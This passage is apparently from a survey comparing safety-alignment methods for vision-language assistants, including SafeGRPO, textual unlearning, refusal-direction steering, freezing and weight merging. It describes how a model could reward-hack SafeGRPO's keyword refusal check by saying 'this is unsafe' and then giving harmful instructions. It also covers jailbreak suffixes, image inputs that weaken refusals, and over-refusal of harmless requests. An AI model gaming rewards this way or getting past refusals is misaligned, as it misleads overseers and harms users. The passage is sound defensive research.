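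Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The average does the job of PPO's value model.

SafeGRPO uses groups of eight answers. If two answers earn 0.875 and six earn 0, the average is about 0.22 and the standard deviation about 0.38, so each of the two good answers has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong.

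The 3,000 training pairs come from VLGuard, SPA-VL and 300 text prompts that Rong and colleagues turned into images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the safety of the image, the text and the two together from 0 to 10, and gave its confidence in each score. Rong and colleagues treated 0 to 3 as unsafe and 7 to 10 as safe, and dropped any pair with a score in between or a confidence below 7. This gives the rules clear labels to check against, but it removes the borderline requests where balance is hardest. Volunteers checked a sample of the labels and found them reliable, though Rong and colleagues report no agreement rate.

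A prompt tells the model to describe the image, tag the image, text and combination as safe or unsafe, and sum up its reasoning. It should then refuse if the combination is unsafe and help if it is safe. The reward is

R = F × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × B)

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. T, the reward for the tags, is 0 if the combined tag is wrong. Otherwise, it is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each correct single-modality tag. B is 1 if the combined tag is right and the model refuses or helps as it should, and 0 otherwise.

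In the example of the neighbour's parcel, only the combination is unsafe. If the model wrongly tags the text as unsafe but gets the other two tags right and refuses, T is 0.75 and B is 1, so the reward is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875. If it tags the combination as safe, the reward is 0, even if it then refuses. If it gets all three tags right but explains how to take the parcel, the reward is 0.5.

The rules check the tags but not the reasoning around them, so a model could get the full reward for correct tags and a confused explanation. They also don't measure how good a helpful answer is, so a vague reply to a safe request gets the same reward as an excellent one, as long as it isn't a refusal. The only protection for answer quality is a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

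### SafeGRPO's results and its keyword test

These are the safety scores for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and 100 is the safest score.

| Training | FigStep | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 86.5 |
| VLGuard | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 90.5 |
| Think-in-Safety | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 88.8 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 94.3 |

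SafeGRPO had the best score on every test, and the smaller 4B model showed the same pattern. On the first three tests, all the trained models scored near the maximum, and SafeGRPO led the models trained to copy answers by only one to three points. SIUO, where the danger comes from the combination of image and text, is better evidence for the method. SafeGRPO led VLGuard there by about four points, which fits a reward that puts so much weight on the combined tag. The models differed more in how many harmless requests they refused, and SafeGRPO did not increase that number.

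Rong and colleagues also trained versions with only the tag reward or only the behavior reward, and both were less safe than the full method. They did not isolate the effect of the step-by-step prompt, which might improve the scores without any training.

The keyword test for refusals is the weakest part of the reward because the model can learn during training to exploit errors in phrase matching. On a harmful request, it could tag everything correctly, write "this is unsafe", and then give the instructions. The test would match the word "unsafe" and count the answer as a refusal, so the model would receive the full reward.

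The opposite error could make ordinary answers worse. If a user photographs a parking sign and asks about Sundays, "You cannot park here on Sundays" may be correct. The test would still count it as a refusal because it contains the word "cannot", and would cut the reward from 1 to 0.5. Over many examples, the model could learn to avoid plain negatives and useful warnings.

The high final scores suggest that the assistant didn't exploit the keyword test on a large scale, because GPT-4o-mini graded whole answers rather than keywords. A subtler change in wording probably wouldn't show up in a safety score. Replacing the keyword test with a model that judges refusals would fix the obvious errors, but it would require more compute, and the assistant could learn to exploit that judge instead.

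### Annotation, computing and stability

| | DPO on SPA-VL | PPO on SPA-VL | Safe RLHF-V | SafeGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 93,258 single preferences | 93,258 single preferences | Helpfulness and safety preferences on about 32,000 prompts | Three safety tags on each of 3,000 pairs |
| Models needed besides the assistant | Reference | Reference, reward, value | Reference, reward, cost, value | Reference |
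| Answers the assistant writes in training | None | One or more per request | One or more per request | Eight per request |
| Main risk | Learning a ranking without using the image | Errors in the reward model | Errors in the cost model, or collapse if λ grows too large | Exploiting the rules |

SafeGRPO needs by far the fewest labels. SPA-VL's two-way check took at least 186,000 judgements by GPT-4V or Gemini, not counting the pairs that Zhang and colleagues discarded. SafeGRPO's rules still compare the model's tags with GPT-5's, so it too depends on a stronger model's judgements of harm, although Rong and colleagues call it "self-rewarded".

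DPO needs the least compute, because the assistant writes no new answers. One pass through SafeGRPO's data requires the assistant to write 24,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. Rong and colleagues trained on four A100 GPUs and Zhang and colleagues on eight, but neither group reports how long the training took. Safe RLHF-V probably needs the most compute, because it requires training two extra models and then running them alongside the assistant.

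These papers don't test all the methods on the same assistant with the same data. Ji and colleagues compare their method with DPO and PPO but not with training on copied answers, while Rong and colleagues do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues don't report a model trained only to copy SPA-VL's chosen answers, which would be the most direct test of whether the preference comparisons added anything.

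DPO is the sensible first choice for a small team that already has suitable preference pairs. Safe RLHF-V makes more sense when helpfulness on sensitive questions matters enough to justify the extra work. SafeGRPO suits models that already write out their reasoning, provided the developer improves the refusal test.

Researchers are still finding new ways to build image preference pairs. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) uses the same DPO loss to teach reasoning across several images, with no focus on safety. It creates some pairs by rule from known labels. If two people in a set of photographs are related, "yes" is the chosen answer and "no" the rejected one, and the reverse if they aren't.

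The same idea could address DPO's weakness with images. A question about where to hang a rope swing is harmless beside a photograph of a garden but worrying beside a photograph of a suicide note. A developer could use the same two answers for both photographs and reverse which one is preferred. The model could not then identify the better answer from the question alone. Shukla and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so whether this would make an assistant safer is unknown.

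## The case for training on text alone

Image-text safety data is expensive to build because someone has to find or generate harmful pictures, match them with requests and write the answers. Large datasets of harmful text already exist, and supporters of text-only training argue that these should be enough because the language-model backbone processes both images and words and generates every answer. A backbone trained not to explain how to make a bomb should decline whether the user types the request or photographs it. The same reasoning would cover audio and video, which would otherwise each need their own safety dataset.

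The argument assumes that the backbone represents a danger in a picture much as it represents the same danger in words. *Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) disputes this. It reports, as Zou and colleagues do, that images shift the backbone's representations, and it concludes that safety learnt from text doesn't transfer. Zong and colleagues' text-only refusal training also did little against FigStep, although training a model to copy refusals is only one way to use text.

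### Unlearning harmful answers

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records, without retraining a model from scratch. In safety work, it means training a model to be less able to produce chosen content. This directly reduces the likelihood of a harmful answer, rather than training the model to refuse as ordinary safety fine-tuning does.

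Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried this on vision-language assistants using only text. They froze the encoder and projector and trained the backbone to minimise

L = −0.5 ℓ_harm + ℓ_refuse + ℓ_keep

Here ℓ_harm is the usual loss on a harmful answer to a harmful request, and its minus sign means that training makes that answer less likely. The term ℓ_refuse is the usual loss on a short refusal to the same request. The term ℓ_keep measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model.

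Suppose the model gives the next word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.6. The loss on that word is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If training cuts the probability to 0.06, the loss rises to about 2.81, and the first term of L falls from −0.26 to −1.41. This term has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability, which could damage the model's ordinary language if nothing opposed it. Other unlearning methods, such as NPO and RMU, use different objectives.

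The refusal term means the method isn't pure unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues included it to keep the answers meaningful, partly because some evaluation tools look for refusal phrases. They don't report a version without it, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from unlearning.

One proposed reason unlearning should help is that it penalises every word of a harmful answer, so the model can still stop partway through one. A model that has only copied refusals may fail to refuse an unfamiliar request, and once it has written a few harmful words, its skill at continuing text leads it to write more. In one example, the unlearned model begins a sentence about manufacturing the drug equipment in a picture and ends it by declining to help. The explanation is plausible, but a few examples don't establish it.

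### How textual unlearning performed

Chakraborty and colleagues used six datasets. Text-only training used harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. VQA-v2 supplied ordinary questions about photographs. The other three contained image-text attacks: FigStep, JailBreakV-28K (a large collection from eight sources) and Jailbreak in Pieces, in which a request refers to dangerous objects shown in the image.

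The researchers used rank-32 LoRA to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on Vicuna, and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is built on Mistral. They compared textual unlearning with unlearning on image-text data and with training on copied refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, as classified by Llama Guard.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF, text only | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV subset | Training hours |
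|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Textual unlearning | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Image-text unlearning on FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Copied refusals on FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Copied refusals on JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Textual unlearning kept every attack success rate below 8% on both assistants, whether measured with Llama Guard or phrase matching. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the attack success rate measured with Llama Guard was about 2% for both image-text attacks.

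Three volunteers also judged answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B without knowing which version had written them. On FigStep, they marked 54% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 5.7% after textual unlearning and 4.6% after image-text unlearning. The image-text model had trained on the same FigStep images, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not set any aside for testing. The text-trained model still came close, which is the best evidence in the paper that unlearning on text carries over to images.

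The models kept most of their general ability after textual unlearning. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQA-v2 went from 68.2% to 68.5%, and LLaVA-1.6-7B's also barely changed. Because VQA-v2 answers are only a word or a short phrase, the published version of *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* adds a test with longer answers. On that test, a model that predicts human preferences scored LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers at −0.31 before unlearning and −0.48 after. LLaVA-1.6-7B's score stayed at 0.96.

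Chakraborty and colleagues do not test their models on harmless requests that sound dangerous in either version of the paper, a serious omission for a method that trains a model to give short refusals. Their tests would probably miss over-refusal, just as visual question sets missed it when Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard alone.

### Did image-text data really add nothing?

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that image-text unlearning has no added benefit over text-only unlearning and takes up to six times as much computing. The difference in computing is believable because every image adds many vectors to the input, and both versions ran on the same type of GPU.

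The claim about benefit is weaker because the two versions differed in more than the presence of images. The text data covered many kinds of harm, while FigStep is small and consists entirely of words printed on images. When the researchers used the more varied JailBreakV data, even training the model to copy refusals lowered the rate on Jailbreak in Pieces to 7.9%, almost the same as textual unlearning. They did not try unlearning on JailBreakV, which would have been the fairer comparison. In the limitations section of the published version, they acknowledge that the image-text data was narrower and may have biased the results.

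The copied-refusal baseline also looks undertrained. The volunteers judged that, after training on FigStep, the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the same FigStep questions. Training on VLGuard, which contains no FigStep examples, cut the same assistant's rate of harmful answers to zero in Zong and colleagues' tests. A comparison with such a weak baseline is weak evidence of how well copied refusals can work.

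The tests may favour text-only training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSBench* that many image-text safety tests reveal the danger in the typed request, so a model can refuse without using the picture. One of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples asks how to plant the objects in the image on a plane and escape undetected, which is recognisably harmful from the text alone. Textual unlearning is therefore a promising, low-compute defence when the wording hints at the danger, but these results don't show that it can replace image-text data.

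### Computing a refusal direction

Newer work instead uses text to find a safety signal already in the backbone, then strengthens it when the input includes an image. The usual signal is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it for 13 text-only chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after each instruction, before the model began its answer. For each layer and position, they calculated

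r = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

They then tried the resulting vectors on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusals best with the least change to other behavior.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (6, 5) and (4, 7), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

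We measure how far an activation lies along this direction by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The harmful average gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, while the harmless average gives 2.8. Adding r to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7), the same activation as one of the harmful prompts.

When Arditi and colleagues added the direction r to the activations of real models, the models refused harmless instructions. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, but strengthening it carelessly produces over-refusal.

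Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. Steering along these directions still produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

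### Steering images with a text direction

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text also works on images. Simply amplifying it in most layers of the three models they examined made the models refuse more unsafe images, but at one layer of Gemma 3 it also made the model refuse 96% of safe images.

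The cause was a component that all images share. Activations for both safe and unsafe images lay far along the refusal direction, so amplifying that direction pushed both towards refusal. Zou and colleagues had found that images shifted activations in the opposite direction in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so the sign of the shift evidently depends on the model. In the newer models, the shift caused refusals of safe images only when steering magnified it.

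D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, corrects for the shared component before it steers:

1. Give the assistant 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts. Compute the direction from the harmful prompts it refuses and the harmless ones it answers.
2. Average its activations on 128 randomly coloured images, and subtract that average from the activation of each new input.
3. If the result points away from refusal, leave the input alone.
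4. Otherwise, push the original activation towards refusal, by the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two text averages.

MARS pushes the activations at one layer while the model produces the first token of its answer, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Measurements on text prompts and the coloured images determine which layer to use.

The two-number example shows why subtracting the average matters. Suppose the coloured images average (5, 6), a harmless photograph produces (4, 6) and a harmful one produces (6, 8). Before correction, the harmless photograph scores 7.2 along the refusal direction, close to the 7.8 of harmful text. Subtracting the average changes the harmless photograph to (−1, 0), which scores −0.6 and gets no push, and the harmful one to (1, 2), which scores 2.2 and gets a push.

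The table shows how often five models refused to caption images from the ViSU test, and how accurate they were on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. Each cell gives the percentage before and after MARS.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
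| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

A direction learnt from text separates safe from unsafe images. Without correction, Molmo2 refused 99% of the safe images, but a correction using eight coloured images removed most of these refusals.

The side effects vary a lot. InternVL3.5 refused one in ten safe images, which would annoy users. Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost a quarter of its MMMU accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal, but "modest" seems too mild for a loss of that size.

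HADES, a test that pairs harmful images with requests, measures something closer to misuse. The five models refused between 77% and 97% of openly harmful typed requests. When D'Incà and colleagues replaced these with a neutral request to explain how to perform the activity shown, the rates fell to between 17% and 65%. With MARS, Gemma 3 refused 59% of the neutral requests and the other four models refused at least 88%. This looks like another case where the models can still refuse but images fail to trigger the refusal.

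The same direction also transferred to video, though unevenly. On requests with harmful videos, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 29% to 88%, while InternVL3.5's rose only from 5% to 12%. Image-text training data still has advantages. On MM-SafetyBench, MARS produced refusal rates between 33% and 85%, compared with at least 98% for SASA, a classifier trained on image-text data that included jailbreaks. But SASA also over-refused more on some models, refusing 71% of the safe ViSU images on Gemma 3.

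### Transferring safety awareness

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) focuses on requests whose wording is harmless until the image gives it a dangerous meaning. In a pilot test, 98% of a model's answers were safe when the harm was in the text, but only 53% when it was in the image.

In a review of 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture in 37% of cases. In the remaining 63%, it responded to the dangerous content but missed what it implied. For example, when asked for tips on swapping the parts of a "mechanical item", it correctly identified the item as a gun and then gave the tips. This supports training on text alone, because in most of these failures the model had recognised the object and only failed to respond with caution.

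Their method, SRT, starts with a different subtraction from Arditi and colleagues':

v = mean(openly harmful text requests that the model refuses) − mean(risky image-text requests that it answers)

Xiao and colleagues add the vector v at different layers and choose the layer where it raises refusals of risky requests much more than refusals of harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this was layer 16, just before the layers that most directly control refusal. They interpret v as an early signal of danger rather than a command to refuse.

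They then train the vector itself, keeping the model's weights frozen. The loss increases if the vector's effect on risky requests weakens, or if the vector changes the model's internal activations or word probabilities on harmless ones. They add the trained vector to the model's activations at run time.

SRT is not a text-only method, since it uses 300 image-text examples from VLSBench and 217 ordinary ones from MM-Vet. The table leaves out the paper's results on both benchmarks because SRT's examples come from them. The first three columns give the percentage of unsafe answers or successful attacks before and after SRT. L-Bench scores open-ended answers about ordinary images, and higher scores are better.

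| Model | SIUO | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | L-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 → 19.8 | 28.6 → 8.2 | 43.1 → 23.1 | 95.1 → 94.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 → 23.4 | 31.8 → 1.0 | 68.7 → 20.1 | 81.7 → 81.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 → 41.3 | 43.0 → 19.6 | 69.6 → 44.6 | 76.2 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 → 31.1 | 42.8 → 1.4 | 77.9 → 34.6 | 76.9 → 78.4 |

The gains don't seem to depend on the VLSBench examples. When Xiao and colleagues built the vector from SIUO instead, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of VLSBench, down from 34.1%. Larger models also improved. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of unsafe answers on SIUO fell from 54.5% to 24.7%. But on HoliSafe requests that combined harmless text with an unsafe image, the four models in the table still failed to refuse 59% to 91% of the time.

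General ability held up well, and the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%. But SIUO contains only risky requests, and Xiao and colleagues report no test of harmless requests that merely look risky. One of their examples suggests such a test would be useful. A user asks how to invite a friend to play a two-handed piano duet, and the photograph shows that the friend has one hand. The original model overlooks this. With SRT, the model notices but says it can't help, and wrongly suggests that the condition may be hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). Suggesting a piece the two could play together would have been kinder and just as safe.

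Both run-time methods depend on the backbone's existing refusals. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts that D'Incà and colleagues used to compute its direction. MARS still raised its refusals by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 on unsafe ViSU images, so even a weak refusal signal was useful. Textual unlearning could strengthen the backbone's refusals first, but neither group tried that combination.

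## The case for protecting the language model's original safety

Supporters of protection argue that if visual training damages the language model's refusals, developers should limit what that training can change rather than strengthen or restore the refusals later. Developers can freeze the language model, mix its original weights back in after training, or block updates along the directions that control refusal.

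Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, provide good evidence that the training itself causes the loss of safety. They trained Llama-2-Chat-7B with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe after removing every example flagged by Llama-Guard-3 or an explicit-image detector. The average attack success rate on two sets of typed harmful requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages stayed at 51.4%, so the training damaged safety without a general loss of language ability. The filters probably missed some harmful examples, but Zong and colleagues also found that cleaning the data left most of the safety loss in place on their 7B model.

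### Freezing the backbone

The strictest protection is to leave the backbone's weights alone and train only new parts. In one such design, the image vectors never join the words in the backbone's input. Instead, the developer inserts new cross-attention layers between the old layers, and these let each word draw information from the image. A new layer changes a word's activation h like this:

h′ = h + A(h, V)

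Here V is the set of image vectors and A is the new layer's output. If the request has no image, the model skips A, so h′ equals h. Every later layer receives the same input as in the original language model, so the word probabilities are also the same. The assistant therefore treats text-only requests as the original did, provided the developer keeps the same system prompt and settings.

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models (2024) use this design. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the 90-billion-parameter version as having a cross-attention adapter that connects a pre-trained vision encoder to the Llama 3.1 text backbone. Meta kept the backbone's weights fixed while training the adapter.

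Another design places image vectors in the same sequence as the words but processes them with separate weights in each layer, known as a visual expert. Words still pass through the original weights. Without an image, the expert is unused, so the model again answers text-only requests as the original language model would. The drawback is that a full set of expert weights can nearly double the size of the backbone.

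Freezing also preserves the backbone's faults. A frozen Vicuna-7B would still comply most of the time when a harmful request carries the "Absolutely, here's" suffix, and a frozen Llama-2-Chat would still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-Chat refused 68% of the safe XSTest prompts before visual training and 20% after.

Freezing gives no such guarantee for requests with images, because A then adds to the activations. In the earlier two-number example of the refusal direction, harmful text had an average activation of (5, 6), which scored 7.8, and harmless text had an average of (2, 2), which scored 2.8. If an image adds (−3, −4) to the harmful activation, the result is (2, 2). The next frozen layer then receives the same activation as an average harmless request, so the model will probably answer, even though the backbone's weights are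 unchanged.

Llama 3.2 Vision has failures of this kind, even though Meta also trained it on safety after adding vision. *ETA* (2024) reports failure rates from about 7% to 44% for the 11-billion-parameter version across several safety tests. *REVEAL* (2025), which tests models in longer conversations about harmful images, found that Llama 3.2 had the highest failure rate of the models tested. These results don't show that the images caused the failures. *REVEAL* ran a text-only version of its conversations only on GPT-4o, so Llama's backbone might have failed the same conversations without images.

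Freezing the language model also limits how well it can use visual information. According to Lee and colleagues, early assistants with frozen language models struggled on visual tasks, so later developers trained the language model too. Current models such as Qwen3-VL are also trained this way. Freezing remains useful when full training would cost too much, as with the very large GLM-5.2.

### Freezing only some layers

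A compromise is to freeze only the layers that matter most for refusals. A 2024 study of text models by Shen Li and colleagues located these "safety layers" in the lower middle of the network, at layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-Chat-7B. Lee and colleagues froze them during visual instruction tuning, then tried freezing other layers for comparison. The table gives percentages, with the attack success rates first.

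| Frozen layers | Typed requests | Requests with images | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 made the model safer, and it did not reduce visual accuracy. Freezing the upper layers lowered accuracy by 16 points and gave no protection, so which layers the developer freezes matters more than how many.

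Freezing the safety layers prevented only about a third of the damage, measured against the original Llama-2-Chat's attack success rate of 10.4% on typed requests. One likely reason is that the layers below them still changed, so the frozen layers received different activations from those they were trained on. The improvement may also be 13 points rather than the table's 17, because Lee and colleagues report 54.4% for the fully trained model in their main results. When they repeated the test on Vicuna, the improvement was 11 points.

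The model still failed on more than nine in ten requests with images. These rates seem inflated, since Lee and colleagues reported a 97.3% failure rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B across three image tests, while Zhang and colleagues found 20.5% for the same model on MM-SafetyBench, the main test of the three. The small effect on images still makes sense, because Li and colleagues found that refusals depend mainly on the typed request, and protecting a model's text safety can't give it a response to harmful images that it never had.

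### Mixing the original weights back in

A developer can also let visual training change the whole backbone and then partly reverse the change. The standard formula, which *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) applies to text models, takes a weighted average of every weight before and after training:

θ_mix = (1 − λ) θ_original + λ θ_trained

The mixing value λ runs from 0, which restores the original backbone, to 1, which keeps the trained one. The encoder and projector stay as they are, because the original language model has nothing to mix with them. Suppose visual training raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.30:

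| λ | Calculation | Mixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.30 | 0.275 |

A middle value of λ can keep both skills if each still works after a partial change. Suppose a harmful request scores 7.8 along the refusal direction in the original model and 2.8 in the trained one, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 5. If the score falls evenly as λ rises, it is 5.3 at λ = 0.5 and the model still refuses. Half of the visual update might also be enough to read most images. But activations pass through many layers of weights, so the score may not fall evenly, and a mixture of two good models can be worse than either.

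Completely restoring the original backbone is usually a mistake. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) calls this a "hard-merge" and reports that it often severely damages visual ability, because the restored language model never learnt to use the output of the encoder and projector.

Mixing all the weights in the same proportion can also work poorly. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) studies vision-language models that lose much of their ability to describe what they see when they are turned into robot-control models. The original vision-language model scored 44.4, 21.7 and 32.5 on one set of measures, while the best uniform mixture scored only 22.2, 15.2 and 22.8. Most of the standard mixtures also became poor at controlling the robot. That study did not test safety, but *AlignMerge* (2025) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues in which common merging methods combined individually safe text models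 into unsafe ones.

More selective methods restore only some of the weights. *AlignMerge* describes one called SafeMerge, which compares each layer's update with a safety-aligned reference model and reverts only the layers that deviate from it. SafeMerge reduced harmful answers from Llama-2 and Qwen text models with little loss of usefulness.

### A merging experiment with images

Lee and colleagues tested merging on vision-language assistants, but they did not mix in the original backbone. They started with an assistant that had already been through visual training and made two versions of it. They fine-tuned one on VLGuard for safety and the other on ordinary conversations about images. They then averaged the two, giving the safety-tuned version a weight of 0.4. These are the percentages for the assistant built on Vicuna-7B:

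| Version | Attack success, typed | Attack success, images | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-tuned | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Safety-tuned | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

With a weight of 0.4, the merged model kept nearly all of the safety-tuned model's safety and eliminated most of its refusals of harmless prompts. Its visual accuracy was still 12.5 points lower than the conversation-tuned model's.

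On Llama-2-Chat, the merged model averaged 61.6% on three tests of visual accuracy, compared with 42.3% for the safety-tuned version, and both had attack success rates below 1%. The safety-tuned version's low average comes almost entirely from MME, a set of two-choice questions on which it scored 2%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. On the other two tests, it was only three to five points below the assistant it was tuned from. Merging may therefore have corrected how the model answers more than it improved its ability to understand images.

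The comparison also appears to leave out a simpler remedy, adding the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues used to reduce over-refusal, because Lee and colleagues seem to have trained the safety-tuned version on VLGuard alone. They also chose the weight of 0.4 using the same tests they report results on, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Merging still appeals to developers who already have both versions, since averaging weights takes no further training. Lee and colleagues needed about an hour on four H100 GPUs for the safety tuning and about six hours for the visual training. But the merged model's safety came from VLGuard, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the original backbone's refusals would survive a merge and work on images.

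### Adding a safety vector

Averaging moves every weight back towards the original, including those that visual training improved. A safety vector targets the weight changes that come from safety training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, define it as the difference between a safety-tuned model and its untuned version, and add a multiple of it to the damaged model:

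δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

θ_repaired = θ_trained + γ δ

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the safe model and 0.12 in the unsafe one, so δ is 0.08. If later training raises the weight to 0.30, adding half of δ raises it further to 0.34, while averaging it with the original 0.20 lowers it to 0.25. The two methods can move a weight in opposite directions.

A suitable unsafe model is hard to find because developers often train a model to be safe and helpful at the same time. Subtracting the weights the model had before that stage would give a vector that contains both safety and helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which leaves most of its helpfulness intact.

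The researchers then repaired versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on maths. Across these versions and three outside safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The models kept most of their performance on their new tasks. On CatQA, the researchers' own test, the rate for fully fine-tuned models fell from 22.2% to 4.3%, but this is weaker evidence because the 100 questions used to make the unsafe copy came from CatQA.

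Later text-only work tries to make the repair more precise. *LSSF* (2026) argues that a safety vector also contains a part that suppresses general ability, and uses a low-rank decomposition to extract the safety part. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. This reverses a known attack that removes the direction from the weights to stop a model from refusing.

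In principle, this could work on a vision-language assistant. LLaVA-1.5's backbone has the same shape as Vicuna's, so a developer could compute a safety vector from Vicuna and add it to LLaVA. The vector would probably restore some refusals of typed requests. Its effect on responses to images is harder to predict, because it would come entirely from text.

### Keeping updates away from refusal directions

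Merging and safety vectors repair damage after training. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent it during training, again on text models only. They freeze the language model and train small modules that edit its activations at chosen layers. Before training, they extract a few directions linked to refusal from the original model. They then add a penalty to the usual task loss:

L = ℓ_task + μ ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

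Here h is an activation before the edit and h′ is the same activation after it. P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a single refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8), an edit of (2, 1) moves the activation by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction, so the penalty is 4μ. An edit of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but it moves the activation by 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 along that direction, so the penalty is zero. The model can learn a new task without penalty as long as the edits don't move the activation along any refusal direction.

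Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets and compared their method with ordinary LoRA. The table gives percentages.

| Training data | AdvBench attack success, LoRA | AdvBench attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
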